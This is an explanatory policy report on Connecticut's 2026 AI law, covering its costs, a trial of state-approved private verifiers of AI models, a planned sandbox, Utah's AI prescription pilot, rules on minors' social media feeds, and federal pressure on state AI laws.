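The complaint is weak for the three of the seven provisions that only require an office to publicize the academy, since adding a paragraph to a newsletter costs almost nothing. The complaint is much stronger for the Office of Higher Education, which has no AI expertise and would need a contractor at $150,000 a year, but must manage "within existing appropriations". The office could hold the meetings cheaply and postpone the competition and the matching of students.

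The inventory and assessments may suffer even without that phrase. The estimate assumes two new analysts, at $314,840 a year with benefits, and $200,000 for computer systems and bias checks. The note's text lists the $200,000 as a yearly cost, but its summary table includes it only in the first year. Bias checks must continue as agencies add and change systems, so a single payment would not be enough. Without the analysts, the department could still publish an inventory, but it would have less time to question an agency that answered "No" about a tool that flags claims.

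The largest item is enforcement. The note estimates that the Attorney General's office needs seven more employees, including three lawyers and two technology analysts, to enforce the Act's rules on business. They would cost about $677,000 with benefits in the first nine months and $887,000 in the following year. The Act itself provides for only one temporary fellow.

The academy's finances are less clear, though it received $500,000 in the 2025 budget and outside partners are helping with its expansion. Section 23 also lets the state spend its computer science education account on workforce programs, but the fiscal note describes the account as "not currently funded". Existing law allows a separate technology talent fund up to $10 million in borrowed money from July 2023 onward. The fund's advisory committee must develop AI training programs with colleges and other providers by July 2027.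 The Act also deleted the committee's old goal of doubling the number of software developers and certain other technology workers in the state, without setting a new numerical target.

The definite costs in the note add up to between $1.7 million and $2 million in the first year. The committee's version would have cost more than $4.2 million, according to the Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis, including $2 million for a health program that the Senate dropped. Legislators removed expensive duties, but they did not include funding in the Act itself for those that remained. In the same session they enabled an investment of about $300 million in early childhood education, according to the Comptroller's office, so the state could probably have found $2 million for this law.

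## The sandbox plan and the trial of independent verification, 2027 to 2031

Connecticut will also try out a new way of regulating AI, in which private bodies will check AI models for safety. Companies whose models pass will be able to use the result in some lawsuits. The Act so far requires only a plan for a second approach, the regulatory sandbox.

HB 5222, which replaced the rule on subscriptions, also repealed the trial in section 33 of the Act and set up a similar one in its own section 47, according to the signed text from the Connecticut General Assembly. Summaries written before HB 5222, such as the one by Freshfields, give a starting date that no longer applies.

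| | Section 33 of the Act (repealed) | Section 47 of Public Act 26-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial starts | July 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Trial ends | June 30, 2030 | March 31, 2031 |
| Minimum standards for checking models | In a memorandum of understanding between the state and each private body | Each private body establishes its own |
| State's evaluation due | December 31, 2028 | Same |
| Report to legislators due | January 31, 2029 | Same |

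The third row shows the most important change. A memorandum would have let the state help write each body's standards. Under section 47, the state can approve or reject what a body proposes and later withdraw its approval, but it does not sign an agreement on the details.

### How the trial works

The law calls an approved private body an independent verification organization ("verifier" for short). The process has six steps:

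1. A body applies to the Department of Consumer Protection and describes the harms it wants to prevent and the risks it will check for.
2. For each risk, it proposes an acceptable level, a way to measure it, a target, and a method for checking that approved models keep meeting the target.
3. It explains its auditing methods, its staff's qualifications, its governance and its policies for avoiding conflicts of interest.
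4. The department approves no more than five applicants.
5. AI companies may then ask a verifier to check a model. No company has to take part, but those that do must take part in a way that is transparent to the public.
6. The verifier shares data with the department and reports to it every year. If a company materially changes a verified model, for example by training it on new data or selling it for a new use, the verifier must have procedures to reassess it and suspend the verification if necessary.

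Section 47 sends the yearly reports to the department, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research says they go to the Attorney General. Under the act, verifiers measure models against "standards reflecting best practices" for preventing injury, property damage, privacy harms and other harms, rather than legal compliance, so a verified AI companion could still break the rules on minors. Pluribus News described the trial differently, as a test of whether companies comply with state privacy and AI laws.

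The commissioner of consumer protection may suspend or revoke a verifier's approval on any of five grounds:

- Its checks are ineffective or misleading.
- It has broken a requirement of section 47.
- It is not independent.
- A verified model has caused the kind of harm that the checks were supposed to prevent, because of a material deficiency in the verifier's methods or standards.
- Its continued participation would not be in the public interest.

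The last ground gives the commissioner wide discretion. Section 47 does not settle what happens to models that a verifier has already passed if the verifier later loses its approval.

### A verified chatbot gives a dangerous answer

Suppose a verifier checks whether chatbots give dangerous advice about household chemicals. It proposes that one dangerous answer in 10,000 is acceptable, and the department agrees. To be 95% confident that a chatbot meets this limit, the verifier would need to ask about 30,000 test questions and get no dangerous answers. If the public asked two million such questions a year, a chatbot exactly at the limit would still give about 200 dangerous answers a year.

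A woman in Waterbury follows one of those answers, breathes in toxic gas and damages her lungs. She sues the company for $90,000. Under section 47, the company may show the jury that its chatbot passed verification, but this is not a complete defense. Her lawyer can still argue that the limit was too loose or that the test questions were nothing like what the woman asked.

In other circumstances the company could not use the verification at all:

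| What happens | Can the company use the verification in court? |
|---|---|
| The woman sues over her lungs | Yes |
| She sues over a fire caused by bad advice on wiring | No, since the approved scope covers only chemicals |
| She sues because the company exposed her private conversations | No, since this is not a claim for injury or property damage |
| The Attorney General sues over false safety claims in advertising | No, since the state brought the case |
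| The verifier had ordered a correction and the company never made it | No |
| The company misled the verifier about the chatbot in a way that mattered | No |
| The company acted willfully, wantonly or recklessly | No |

As the third row shows, a verifier may check for privacy harms, but section 47 does not help a company that passes if somebody sues it over privacy. The company may even be worse off than one that hired an unapproved auditor, because section 47 bars only evidence from approved verifiers. The ordinary rules of evidence would apply to the unapproved auditor's report.

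The last row could cause trouble at trial. If the woman accuses the company of recklessness, the judge may have to decide whether it was reckless before the jury can hear about the verification, even though recklessness may be one of the main questions in the case. The wording is also loose, because if a company was reckless, none of the rule on evidence applies, including the part that keeps verification out of other cases. The Office of Legislative Research reads this to mean that such a company cannot use the evidence, which is surely what legislators intended.

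The reward may also be smaller than it looks. Courts in negligence cases often let a defendant show that it followed an industry standard, even without a special statute. If the chatbot company is based in another state, it could probably move a $90,000 suit to federal court, which generally applies its own rules of evidence. Section 47 would then matter less, though the company might still persuade the judge to admit the verification.

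### From regulatory markets to a Connecticut trial

The idea comes from academic work on "regulatory markets". *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes a model in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses several private regulators, and companies buy regulation from one of them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives banking as an example. A government could set a threshold for consumers' access to credit, and each private regulator would have to show that the banks it oversees meet it.

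The private regulators compete for customers, but in theory they cannot do so by being lax, because a regulator that misses the government's targets loses its license. *Regulatory Markets* adds that this works only if the government has the expertise to judge the results and the threat of losing a license is realistic. *Both eyes open* (2023), another paper that models such a market, also assumes that the government can force every AI company that wants to deploy an advanced system to work with a regulator.

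Connecticut's trial lacks two of these elements. Companies can stay out of it, and the applicants propose the targets. The nonprofit Fathom, which had asked legislators for such a program in March, nevertheless described the trial as one in which the state sets the safety standards. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who helped develop the theory, likewise praised the law because "government sets the safety outcomes". The department has some control because it can refuse a weak proposal, but it does not set the targets itself, and section 47 does not give it a standard for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

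Fathom has promoted the idea in several states. The organization says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from AI laboratories. In April, Virginia's governor signed a law that Fathom (2026) also supported, but the law only requires a legislative commission to study the idea.

California has gone further with SB 813. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* shows that the bill passed the state Senate 31–7 in January 2026, when it would still have created a state AI safety commission. The final version gives the commission's work to an existing agency. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* identifies Fathom as the bill's sponsor, which in California means an outside group that backs a bill. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

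| | Connecticut, section 47 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Trial from October 2027 to March 2031 | No end date; the state must write its criteria by January 1, 2028 |
| Number of verifiers | At most five | No limit |
| Participation by AI companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Payment by the company under review | No specific rule | Allowed at reasonable market rates, but never dependent on the result |
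| Use in court | Only in private suits over injury or property damage, within the approved scope | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm caused by AI |

California's rule on evidence is broader because it does not exclude privacy claims and does not expressly exclude cases that the state brings. Newsom also signed AB 1405 that day, which creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported.

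The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the country. Lamont had signed HB 5222 three months earlier, so the claim is true only if a temporary trial does not count as the same kind of law. Connecticut's evaluation must recommend a way for states to recognize each other's verifications where that would be useful. A company would have more reason to pay for verification if it counted in both states.

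### The case for private verifiers

Supporters' first argument is that government lacks expertise, which Fathom calls a "technical deficit". Connecticut is a good example. The department in charge of the trial also oversees plumbers, liquor permits and cannabis shops, and it has to run the trial within its existing budget. Private bodies can hire specialists at salaries the state would struggle to match.

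The second argument is that a verifier can respond faster than the legislature. Maroney said that "the technology changes faster than the ability to regulate it". Connecticut's legislature meets for only a few months a year, while a verifier could add a new test within weeks of finding a new danger. Section 47 does not prescribe any particular test, so it is less open than most of the Act to the complaint that AI rules soon go out of date.

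Representative Rutigliano, a Republican, liked the "light regulatory touch". Companies join to get a seal of approval to show customers or evidence for a future lawsuit. Relying on these incentives is a weakness because the companies most likely to volunteer are those that already expect to pass. A careless developer can stay out without penalty under section 47, and its users then get no benefit from the trial.

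### Who pays the verifier

Section 47 does not provide public money for verifiers, so they will probably charge the companies whose models they check. A verifier that fails too many models may lose customers.

Other industries give reason to worry about this. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that issued those securities paid for the ratings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied environmental auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited. The auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The reports became more accurate, and the factories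 reduced their pollution.

Fathom cites financial auditing and product certification as proof that the approach works, but those industries often have strict rules on independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several that are standard in finance and information security: public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before an auditor can take a job with a client, and limits on selling the client other services. It also notes that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under review and that everyone else involved disclose any stake they have.

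Section 47 requires only that applicants submit their own policies on conflicts of interest. The commissioner can reject a poor policy, ask for more information and remove a verifier that is not independent, but the law does not define independence. A verifier could own shares in a client, or charge a higher fee for a pass, without breaking an express rule. Adopting California's ban on fees that depend on the result would be an easy improvement.

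### Competition to be lenient

With up to five verifiers to choose from, a company can look for the one whose check is easiest to pass. If a second verifier proposed an acceptable level of one dangerous answer in 1,000, it would need only about 3,000 test questions with no dangerous answers, instead of 30,000. Its check would be cheaper to run and easier to pass. Both verifications would be admissible in court, and the jury would learn of the difference only if somebody pointed it out.

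The main safeguard is the department's power to reject the second verifier. Applicants must also propose metrics that can show whether their acceptable level "produce[s] beneficial outcomes". Because there can be at most five verifiers, the department can compare their data directly. If one passes nearly every model and the others do not, the department has reason to investigate. These safeguards are better than those the rating agencies faced, but they depend on staff who understand the tests, and the department has no new money to hire them.

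### Whether the tests are good enough

Even an honest and strict verifier can measure only what its tests can detect. Two competent verifiers could disagree about the same product, as the studies of résumé-screening models suggest. Tests can also miss dangers from unusual use. A prescription program in Utah had no reported serious incidents in its first three months, but outside testers who tried to misuse it found potential vulnerabilities.

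Connecticut deals with this partly by requiring checks to continue after a model passes. Applicants must also explain, where appropriate, how their methods fit guidance from bodies such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, though this requirement helps only where good guidance exists.

The department must finish evaluating the trial 15 months after it begins, with help from the University of Connecticut. In that time the department has to write an application form and choose verifiers, and the verifiers have to find clients and test the clients' models. The evaluation can show how many companies joined and how their models did in the tests. It will almost certainly come too early to show how juries treat a verification, since an injury would have to happen and a lawsuit reach a jury first. The trial continues for another 27 months after the evaluation is due, so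 legislators could wait for better evidence before making it permanent.

### A sandbox on paper

The idea for the sandbox came from Lamont's SB 86, and HB 5222 did not change the Act's section on it. Companies cannot apply yet because the Act only requires planning for a sandbox, as the Future of Privacy Forum stresses.

From July 1, 2027, the Commissioner of Economic and Community Development must plan a program in which companies could test new products for a limited time under lighter licensing and other state requirements. The commissioner must consult the heads of the banking, insurance, public health and administrative services departments. Recommendations for any necessary legislation are due on January 1, 2028, in time for the session that begins that February. Legislators would then have to pass another law.

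The signed act gives the sandbox one purpose, to create "a competitive business environment" for AI. It lists no conditions for protecting the people on whom companies would test their products. The commissioner does not have to consult the Attorney General or the Department of Consumer Protection, although both enforce rules that a company might want relaxed. The plan could still include strong protections, and the legislature can add them.

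The commissioner must also contact states that already have sandboxes and assess whether a shared program is feasible. The Future of Privacy Forum names Utah, Texas and Delaware as states with sandboxes. A shared program would let a company test a product in several states under one agreement, which would partly address Lamont's earlier complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

### What Utah has tried

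Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes how a company negotiates its own set of rules with the office. The first draft of SB 5 would have created an office and a "Learning Laboratory" in Connecticut with nearly the same names as Utah's.

Utah's early agreements were with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, for software that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The best-documented agreement came next, with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions only for medicines that a patient already takes for certain chronic conditions. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

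The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases:

| Phase | What a human clinician does |
|---|---|
| One | Reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them |
| Three | Reviews a random sample |

The program moves to the next phase only if the AI proved safe in the previous one. But on April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program because they feared that the AI would authorize refills without enough clinical oversight. The state refused the next day, arguing that a physician was still checking every decision because the program was in phase one. That argument answers the concern about risk to patients in April well, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases. The state also promised to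 involve the board more in reviewing future proposals, which suggests that it should have done so earlier.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the clinicians disagreed, the company's analysis rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases, though patients and pharmacists had mentioned advantages such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages. These results show that the AI can work safely when a clinician checks everything, which is the easiest test, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform alone.

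A state can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) points out that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either. Utah could go ahead because the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene. A Connecticut sandbox for medical products would also need federal regulators to hold back, and they could change their minds.

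Utah expanded the program in October 2026. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports new trials in areas including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined. Using outside evaluators is worth copying, because Doctronic itself supplied much of the early safety data.

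Utah law requires the state's office to report on the program's findings and outcomes to a legislative committee before November 30 each year. Connecticut's commissioner should therefore be able to read the 2026 report before starting work on the plan and the 2027 report about a month before finishing it.

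## Social media feeds for minors, from January 2028

The Act's last rules to take effect cover social media feeds. From January 1, 2028, section 39 requires a platform to get a parent's consent before using what it knows about a minor to decide which posts to show them. The House passed a narrower bill, HB 6857, by 121–26 in 2025, but the Senate never voted on it, according to Ungovr's *Connecticut*, a guide to online safety laws. Section 39 comes from Lamont's HB 5037 of 2026.

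### What counts as a personalized feed

Section 39 covers any website or app that, as a significant part of its service, recommends, selects or ranks text, images or videos that its users post. It exempts government sites, platforms that mainly sell goods, and platforms that schools use solely for education under a contract. The text published by the Connecticut General Assembly sets no minimum size for platforms, so a local forum that suggests discussions based on what a member has read needs the same consent as Instagram.

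A feed is personalized if the choice of posts depends, even in part, on information associated with the user or the user's device. If a teenager watches three horse videos and the app then offers a fourth from a stranger, that is a personalized recommendation. A list of the day's most popular posts is not personalized if everyone gets the same list.

A 14-year-old without a parent's consent would lose the stranger's horse video but could still see:

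- posts from accounts, pages and groups that they follow and have asked to see
- the results of their own searches
- private messages
- the next item in a series by the same creator
- posts that the platform chose without using information about them

The platform could show posts from followed accounts newest first, but not in the order it predicts will hold the teenager's attention. It may use privacy settings, accessibility settings and technical information about the device. It may also use information that it does not keep linked to the user, unless that information concerns the user's earlier interactions with posts. This might allow the platform to list posts from near the user's current location.

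### How a platform decides who is a minor

The platform must use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine that a user is not a minor before showing them a personalized feed without a parent's consent. The Act does not specify a method or whether asking for a birth date is enough.

If the platform has used such methods and still cannot tell whether a user is a minor, it must presume that the user is an adult. For example, if a tool that estimates age from a face puts a 15-year-old between 16 and 21, the teenager gets the full feed unless the platform obtains actual knowledge of their age, such as from a parent's report.

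This presumption applies only to the feed rule. A platform may omit the warning label only for users it has "reasonably determined" to be adults, so a 35-year-old whose age the tool cannot establish would get both the personalized feed and the warnings. The rules on default settings for minors have no presumption either, so a platform could violate them with a minor it had honestly failed to identify, though it could argue that the violation was not willful and that it owes no civil penalty.

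The platform must delete the information it collects for an age check immediately after the attempt, and may not use it for anything else unless another law requires it to. The same applies to information it collects to verify a parent's consent. The platform can presumably keep the result of an age check, since it would otherwise have to repeat the check at every visit.

According to CT Mirror, digital rights groups objected that HB 5037 would lead companies to collect data about adults too, just as legislators were trying to help people remove their data from the internet. The deletion rule reduces the risk of a later leak, but users can't easily confirm that a company has followed it. The presumption lets platforms avoid the most intrusive checks, but it also lets more minors go undetected.

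Parents also objected that the state was taking over decisions that belonged to families. Section 39 leaves the decision about the feed to parents, but those who want to keep the current arrangement will have to verify their identity on each platform. The bill's supporters answered that heavy social media use was harming children and that the state had to act.

### The default settings

A parent's consent does not remove every limit. A platform must apply four settings to minors by default:

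- no more than one hour a day of personalized feed
- no notifications about recommended posts before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. Eastern time
- no messages from users the minor is not connected to, who also cannot see or answer the minor's posts
- no "sensitive content"

The one-hour limit matters only to minors whose parents have consented, since other minors should get no personalized feed. It does not apply to time on the rest of the platform. Parents can choose a different daily limit or different hours for notifications.

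The Act does not expressly forbid teenagers from changing these settings. It lets parents control three of them, which suggests that legislators wanted parents to decide, but a "default" is usually a setting the user can change. If teenagers can change these defaults, the one-hour limit will be effectively optional.

The rule on sensitive content adds little, because the Act defines sensitive content as content that the platform considers a violation of its own standards, and platforms generally try to remove such posts for everyone. A platform with looser standards would have to hide less from minors.

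### Four hours with the warning label

The warning cites the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesperson. It says that social media may benefit some young users but is "associated with significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven safe". Platforms must display the warning in black on white inside a black border.

Suppose a 14-year-old in Norwalk uses one app for four hours in a day. A parent has consented to the personalized feed and kept the default settings, and the teenager uses up the hour of personalized feed first.

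| Time | Use so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7:30 a.m. | None | A warning fills at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds, and the teenager cannot close it |
| 8:00 a.m. | 30 minutes | The teenager leaves for school; notifications about recommended posts may begin |
| 3:00 p.m. | 30 minutes | The teenager returns to the personalized feed, with no new warning |
| 3:30 p.m. | 1 hour | The personalized feed stops; followed accounts, searches and messages remain |
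| 5:00 p.m. | 2.5 hours | The teenager takes a break until 8:00 p.m. |
| 8:30 p.m. | 3 hours | A warning fills at least 25% of the screen for 10 seconds, unless the teenager closes it |
| 9:00 p.m. | 3.5 hours | Notifications about recommended posts must stop |
| 9:30 p.m. | 4 hours | The smaller warning appears again |

The three warnings take up at most 50 seconds of the four hours if the platform shows them for the minimum time. Without a parent's consent, the teenager would see the same warnings but no personalized feed.

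All these limits apply to each platform separately. A teenager who spent two hours on each of two apps would see two opening warnings and none of the later ones, and could watch two hours of personalized feed.

### The yearly figures

By March 1 each year, starting in 2028, each platform must publish its number of users in Connecticut, the share with a parent's consent, the shares with the default settings for minors on and off, and the average daily time on the platform by age and hour of the day. The first figures will cover 2027, before the rules apply, so they can serve as a baseline. The effect of the rules will not be visible until March 2029.

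The figure on consent will be hard to interpret because it is a share of all users, and the Act does not require platforms to publish the number of minors. A figure of 2% could mean that parents had consented for half of a platform's minors or for a tenth of them.

### Evidence on feeds, time limits and warnings

Personalized feeds hold people's attention. In an experiment with more than 40,000 adult Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The study did not test whether such a feed would make teenagers feel better.

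Leaving social media seems to help adults slightly. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to give up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the same election and compared them with people who left for one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. The larger effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Changing only the order of posts would probably do less. However, teenagers may react more strongly than adults, and the average effect can be small even when a few people are strongly affected.

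States cite more worrying evidence. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes a 2019 internal Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the brief, Meta then ended the study. The brief also cites a Meta survey in which 8.4% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had seen content about self-harm in the past week, compared with 6.7% of all users. Minnesota selected this evidence to support its side in a lawsuit, and the survey measures exposure rather than harm. The state also concedes that studies have not definitively proved that social media causes poor mental health.

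The effect of a time limit depends heavily on how strict it is. Melissa Hunt and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked some of 143 students to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of three platforms. After three weeks, these students were less lonely and depressed than those who had carried on as usual. According to documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, the company's tool, with a default limit of 60 minutes, reduced teenagers' daily use only from about 108.5 minutes to 107. TikTok's users could continue past the limit by entering a passcode, so the effect of Connecticut's default may depend on whether teenagers can switch it off.

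The case for warning labels rests largely on evidence from tobacco. In a four-week trial with 2,149 smokers, Noel Brewer and colleagues found that 40% of those with picture warnings on their packs tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. Connecticut's label has only text, and there is little evidence on whether a text label would change how much teenagers use an app.

### How courts have treated similar rules

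NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged many of these laws under the First Amendment. Most of the rulings so far are preliminary, so judges have decided only which side is likely to win.

| Rule in section 39 | Similar rule elsewhere | What has happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's consent for a personalized feed | California | Judge refused to block it; appeal under way |
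| One hour a day of that feed | California; Virginia, for whole platforms | Judge refused to block California's; Virginia's blocked |
| Contact only with connected users | California | Courts refused to block it |
| Hours for notifications | California | Blocked |
| Yearly figures | California | Blocked |
| Warning label | Colorado; Minnesota | Colorado's blocked; Minnesota's on hold |

### Whether a feed is speech

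California's SB 976 is the closest model for section 39. NetChoice's *Opening Brief* (2025) argued that requiring a parent's consent for personalized feeds restricts protected expression. The industry relies on a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*, which treated a platform's choices about what content to allow as expression, like a newspaper editor's choices. The California Attorney General's *Answering Brief* (2025) replied that the law should face at most "intermediate scrutiny", which allows a law to burden some speech if it serves an important interest without going much further than necessary.

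In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left most of California's law in place. The judges reasoned that an algorithm is more likely to be speech if it carries out human editorial decisions than if it only responds to what users do. NetChoice could not settle that question for all its members at once, because their algorithms differ. The court blocked a rule against showing minors the number of "likes" on a post, but section 39 has no such rule. Connecticut was one of 24 states that backed California.

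Meta, TikTok and YouTube then brought their own challenge, but on August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Davila called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgment when it bans posts about self-harm, but only predicts what the user will watch when it shows cat videos. California had told the court about a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed.

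The companies appealed, and MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported in October that California had asked the appeals court to uphold the restrictions. The court did not appear to have ruled by early December.

*California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that teenagers have a right to receive recommended posts from other users. Davila's mirror does not fully answer this argument, because the posts are speech even if their order is not. A state can reply that teenagers may still search for any post or follow its author. That reply is convincing for teenagers who know what to look for, but less convincing for an isolated teenager who does not know that a group of similar people exists.

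Section 39 applies when a platform uses personal information even "in part", so it covers feeds that mix editorial choices with predictions. A platform whose staff shape its recommendations would have the best case against the section.

### Time limits and parental consent

Virginia's law set a default limit of one hour a day for users under 16 (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). That limit applied to the platforms themselves, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia’s Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). Connecticut's limit is easier to defend because a teenager who reaches it can still read, post and talk to friends.

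Courts disagree about laws that require a parent's consent to open an account. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reported that a judge blocked Nebraska's consent requirement and age checks in June 2026 but left in place a dashboard for parents. Ohio won its appeal that month, but MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026) reported in August that the state still could not enforce its law. Section 39 lets minors open accounts without a parent's consent, but its age checks could still deter adults who want to read anonymously. California's age checks begin in January 2027, a year before Connecticut's, so Connecticut may see how courts treat them before its own begin.

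### The warning label

Minnesota's law requires a mental health warning whenever a user signs in. NetChoice sued in April 2026, and the law was on hold on July 1, the day it was due to start (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*).

As in its New York case, NetChoice mainly objects that Minnesota's warning label law compels speech, in this case on a "highly controversial topic", according to a complaint quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). It also objects that the law exempts television networks and gaming platforms. In a similar case, a judge blocked Colorado's pop-up notifications for minors in an initial ruling in November 2025, according to Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025).

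The Minnesota Attorney General compares the label to health warnings on cigarettes. Users give platforms their data and attention in exchange for the service, so signing in is a commercial transaction, and states have more freedom to require disclosures in commerce if they are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Minnesota argues that its label reports only a correlation, which is well established even though the cause is disputed. It also cites two verdicts from March 2026, in which one jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety and another held Meta and Google responsible for a young woman's depression and anxiety. MPR News (2026) reported that SAVE, a suicide prevention group, supports the law.

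Connecticut can use most of these arguments. Its label also describes an association, although "has not been proven safe" could suggest more than that. The label's size is a bigger problem. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit struck down a San Francisco warning that had to fill 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks, after the city's own expert said that half the size would be enough. Minnesota argues that its label differs from San Francisco's because platforms choose the size and the label disappears once the user acknowledges it. Connecticut's opening warning takes up at least 75% of the screen, and users cannot close it for 30 seconds.

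Rulings from California or Minnesota would not bind Connecticut's federal courts, which follow the Second Circuit in New York. That court held in 2025 that a law requiring social networks to disclose their content moderation policies regulated commercial speech. The holding may help Connecticut defend both the label and the yearly figures. NetChoice's case against New York's labels could produce a more direct precedent. Legislators could strengthen the state's position before 2028 by making the opening warning smaller and letting users close it.

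## Other states' laws and federal pressure, December 2025 to December 2026

The Act faces threats from the federal government as well as from lawsuits by technology companies. On December 11, 2025, less than five months before the House passed SB 5, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Since then, the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit over Colorado's law, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state rules. None of this had displaced any part of the Act by early December 2026.

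### What the executive order can and cannot do

In the order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argues that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups. He also argues that some states push companies to build "ideological bias" into their models and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The order names only one law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024. According to Bullock's (2025) LawAI commentary, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a draft that leaked in November 2025 also criticized California's SB 53.

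An executive order cannot by itself override a state law, because it is only an instruction from the president to federal officials. Congress can override a state law, and so can an agency using power Congress has given it. If a state disagrees, the courts decide. In his order, Trump directs agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and prepare federal rules, but he doesn't claim to cancel any state law.

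| What the order requires | Due in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10 | Attorney General set it up on January 9 |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11 | States were still waiting for full guidance at the end of September |
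| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Proposed in July; apparently not final |
| A Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| A proposal for Congress | No date | White House released it in March |

The order suggests two main grounds for lawsuits. One is that a state law conflicts with an existing federal regulation, but few federal regulations deal with AI. The other is that a state law violates the Constitution's commerce clause, which courts use to limit state laws that burden trade between states.

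Bullock thinks the commerce argument would probably fail against the best-known state AI laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive this kind of challenge unless they deliberately favor local businesses. Under a test from a 1970 case about Arizona cantaloupe packing, courts can also strike down a law whose burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, but judges are reluctant to second-guess a legislature on whether a safety rule is worth the burden.

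Connecticut's rules treat chatbot companies in Hartford and San Francisco alike, so they should pass the 2023 test. The state would have a weaker legal case if it used the words "any workplace" in the section on frontier developers to regulate an office in California.

### The threat to withhold money

Bullock expects the funding conditions to influence states more than the lawsuits. The conditions apply mainly to a $42.45 billion federal program for extending fast internet service. States hoped to spend about $21 billion of it, called "non-deployment" money, on something other than building networks. Under the order, a state on the Commerce Department's list would lose its share of that money as far as federal law allows.

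The order also tells agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other grants. A state that already has an AI law might have to promise not to enforce it for as long as the grant lasts. If Connecticut accepted such a condition in return for a job-training grant, for example, Attorney General Tong might be unable to enforce the hiring-notice requirements against employers for several years.

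So far the threat has mostly not been carried out. NTIA, the agency in charge of the broadband program, postponed its guidance in March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On September 3 it directed some of the money toward homes and businesses without service, but the next day it said more guidance would not come right away. Keith (2026) reported on September 30, in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, that states still did not know how they could use all of the money.

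Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the agencies' tasks as tough and their timetable as tight, since the policies have to survive court challenges. The Commerce Department's missing list matters most, because the broadband condition and the Federal Communications Commission's proceeding both depend on it.

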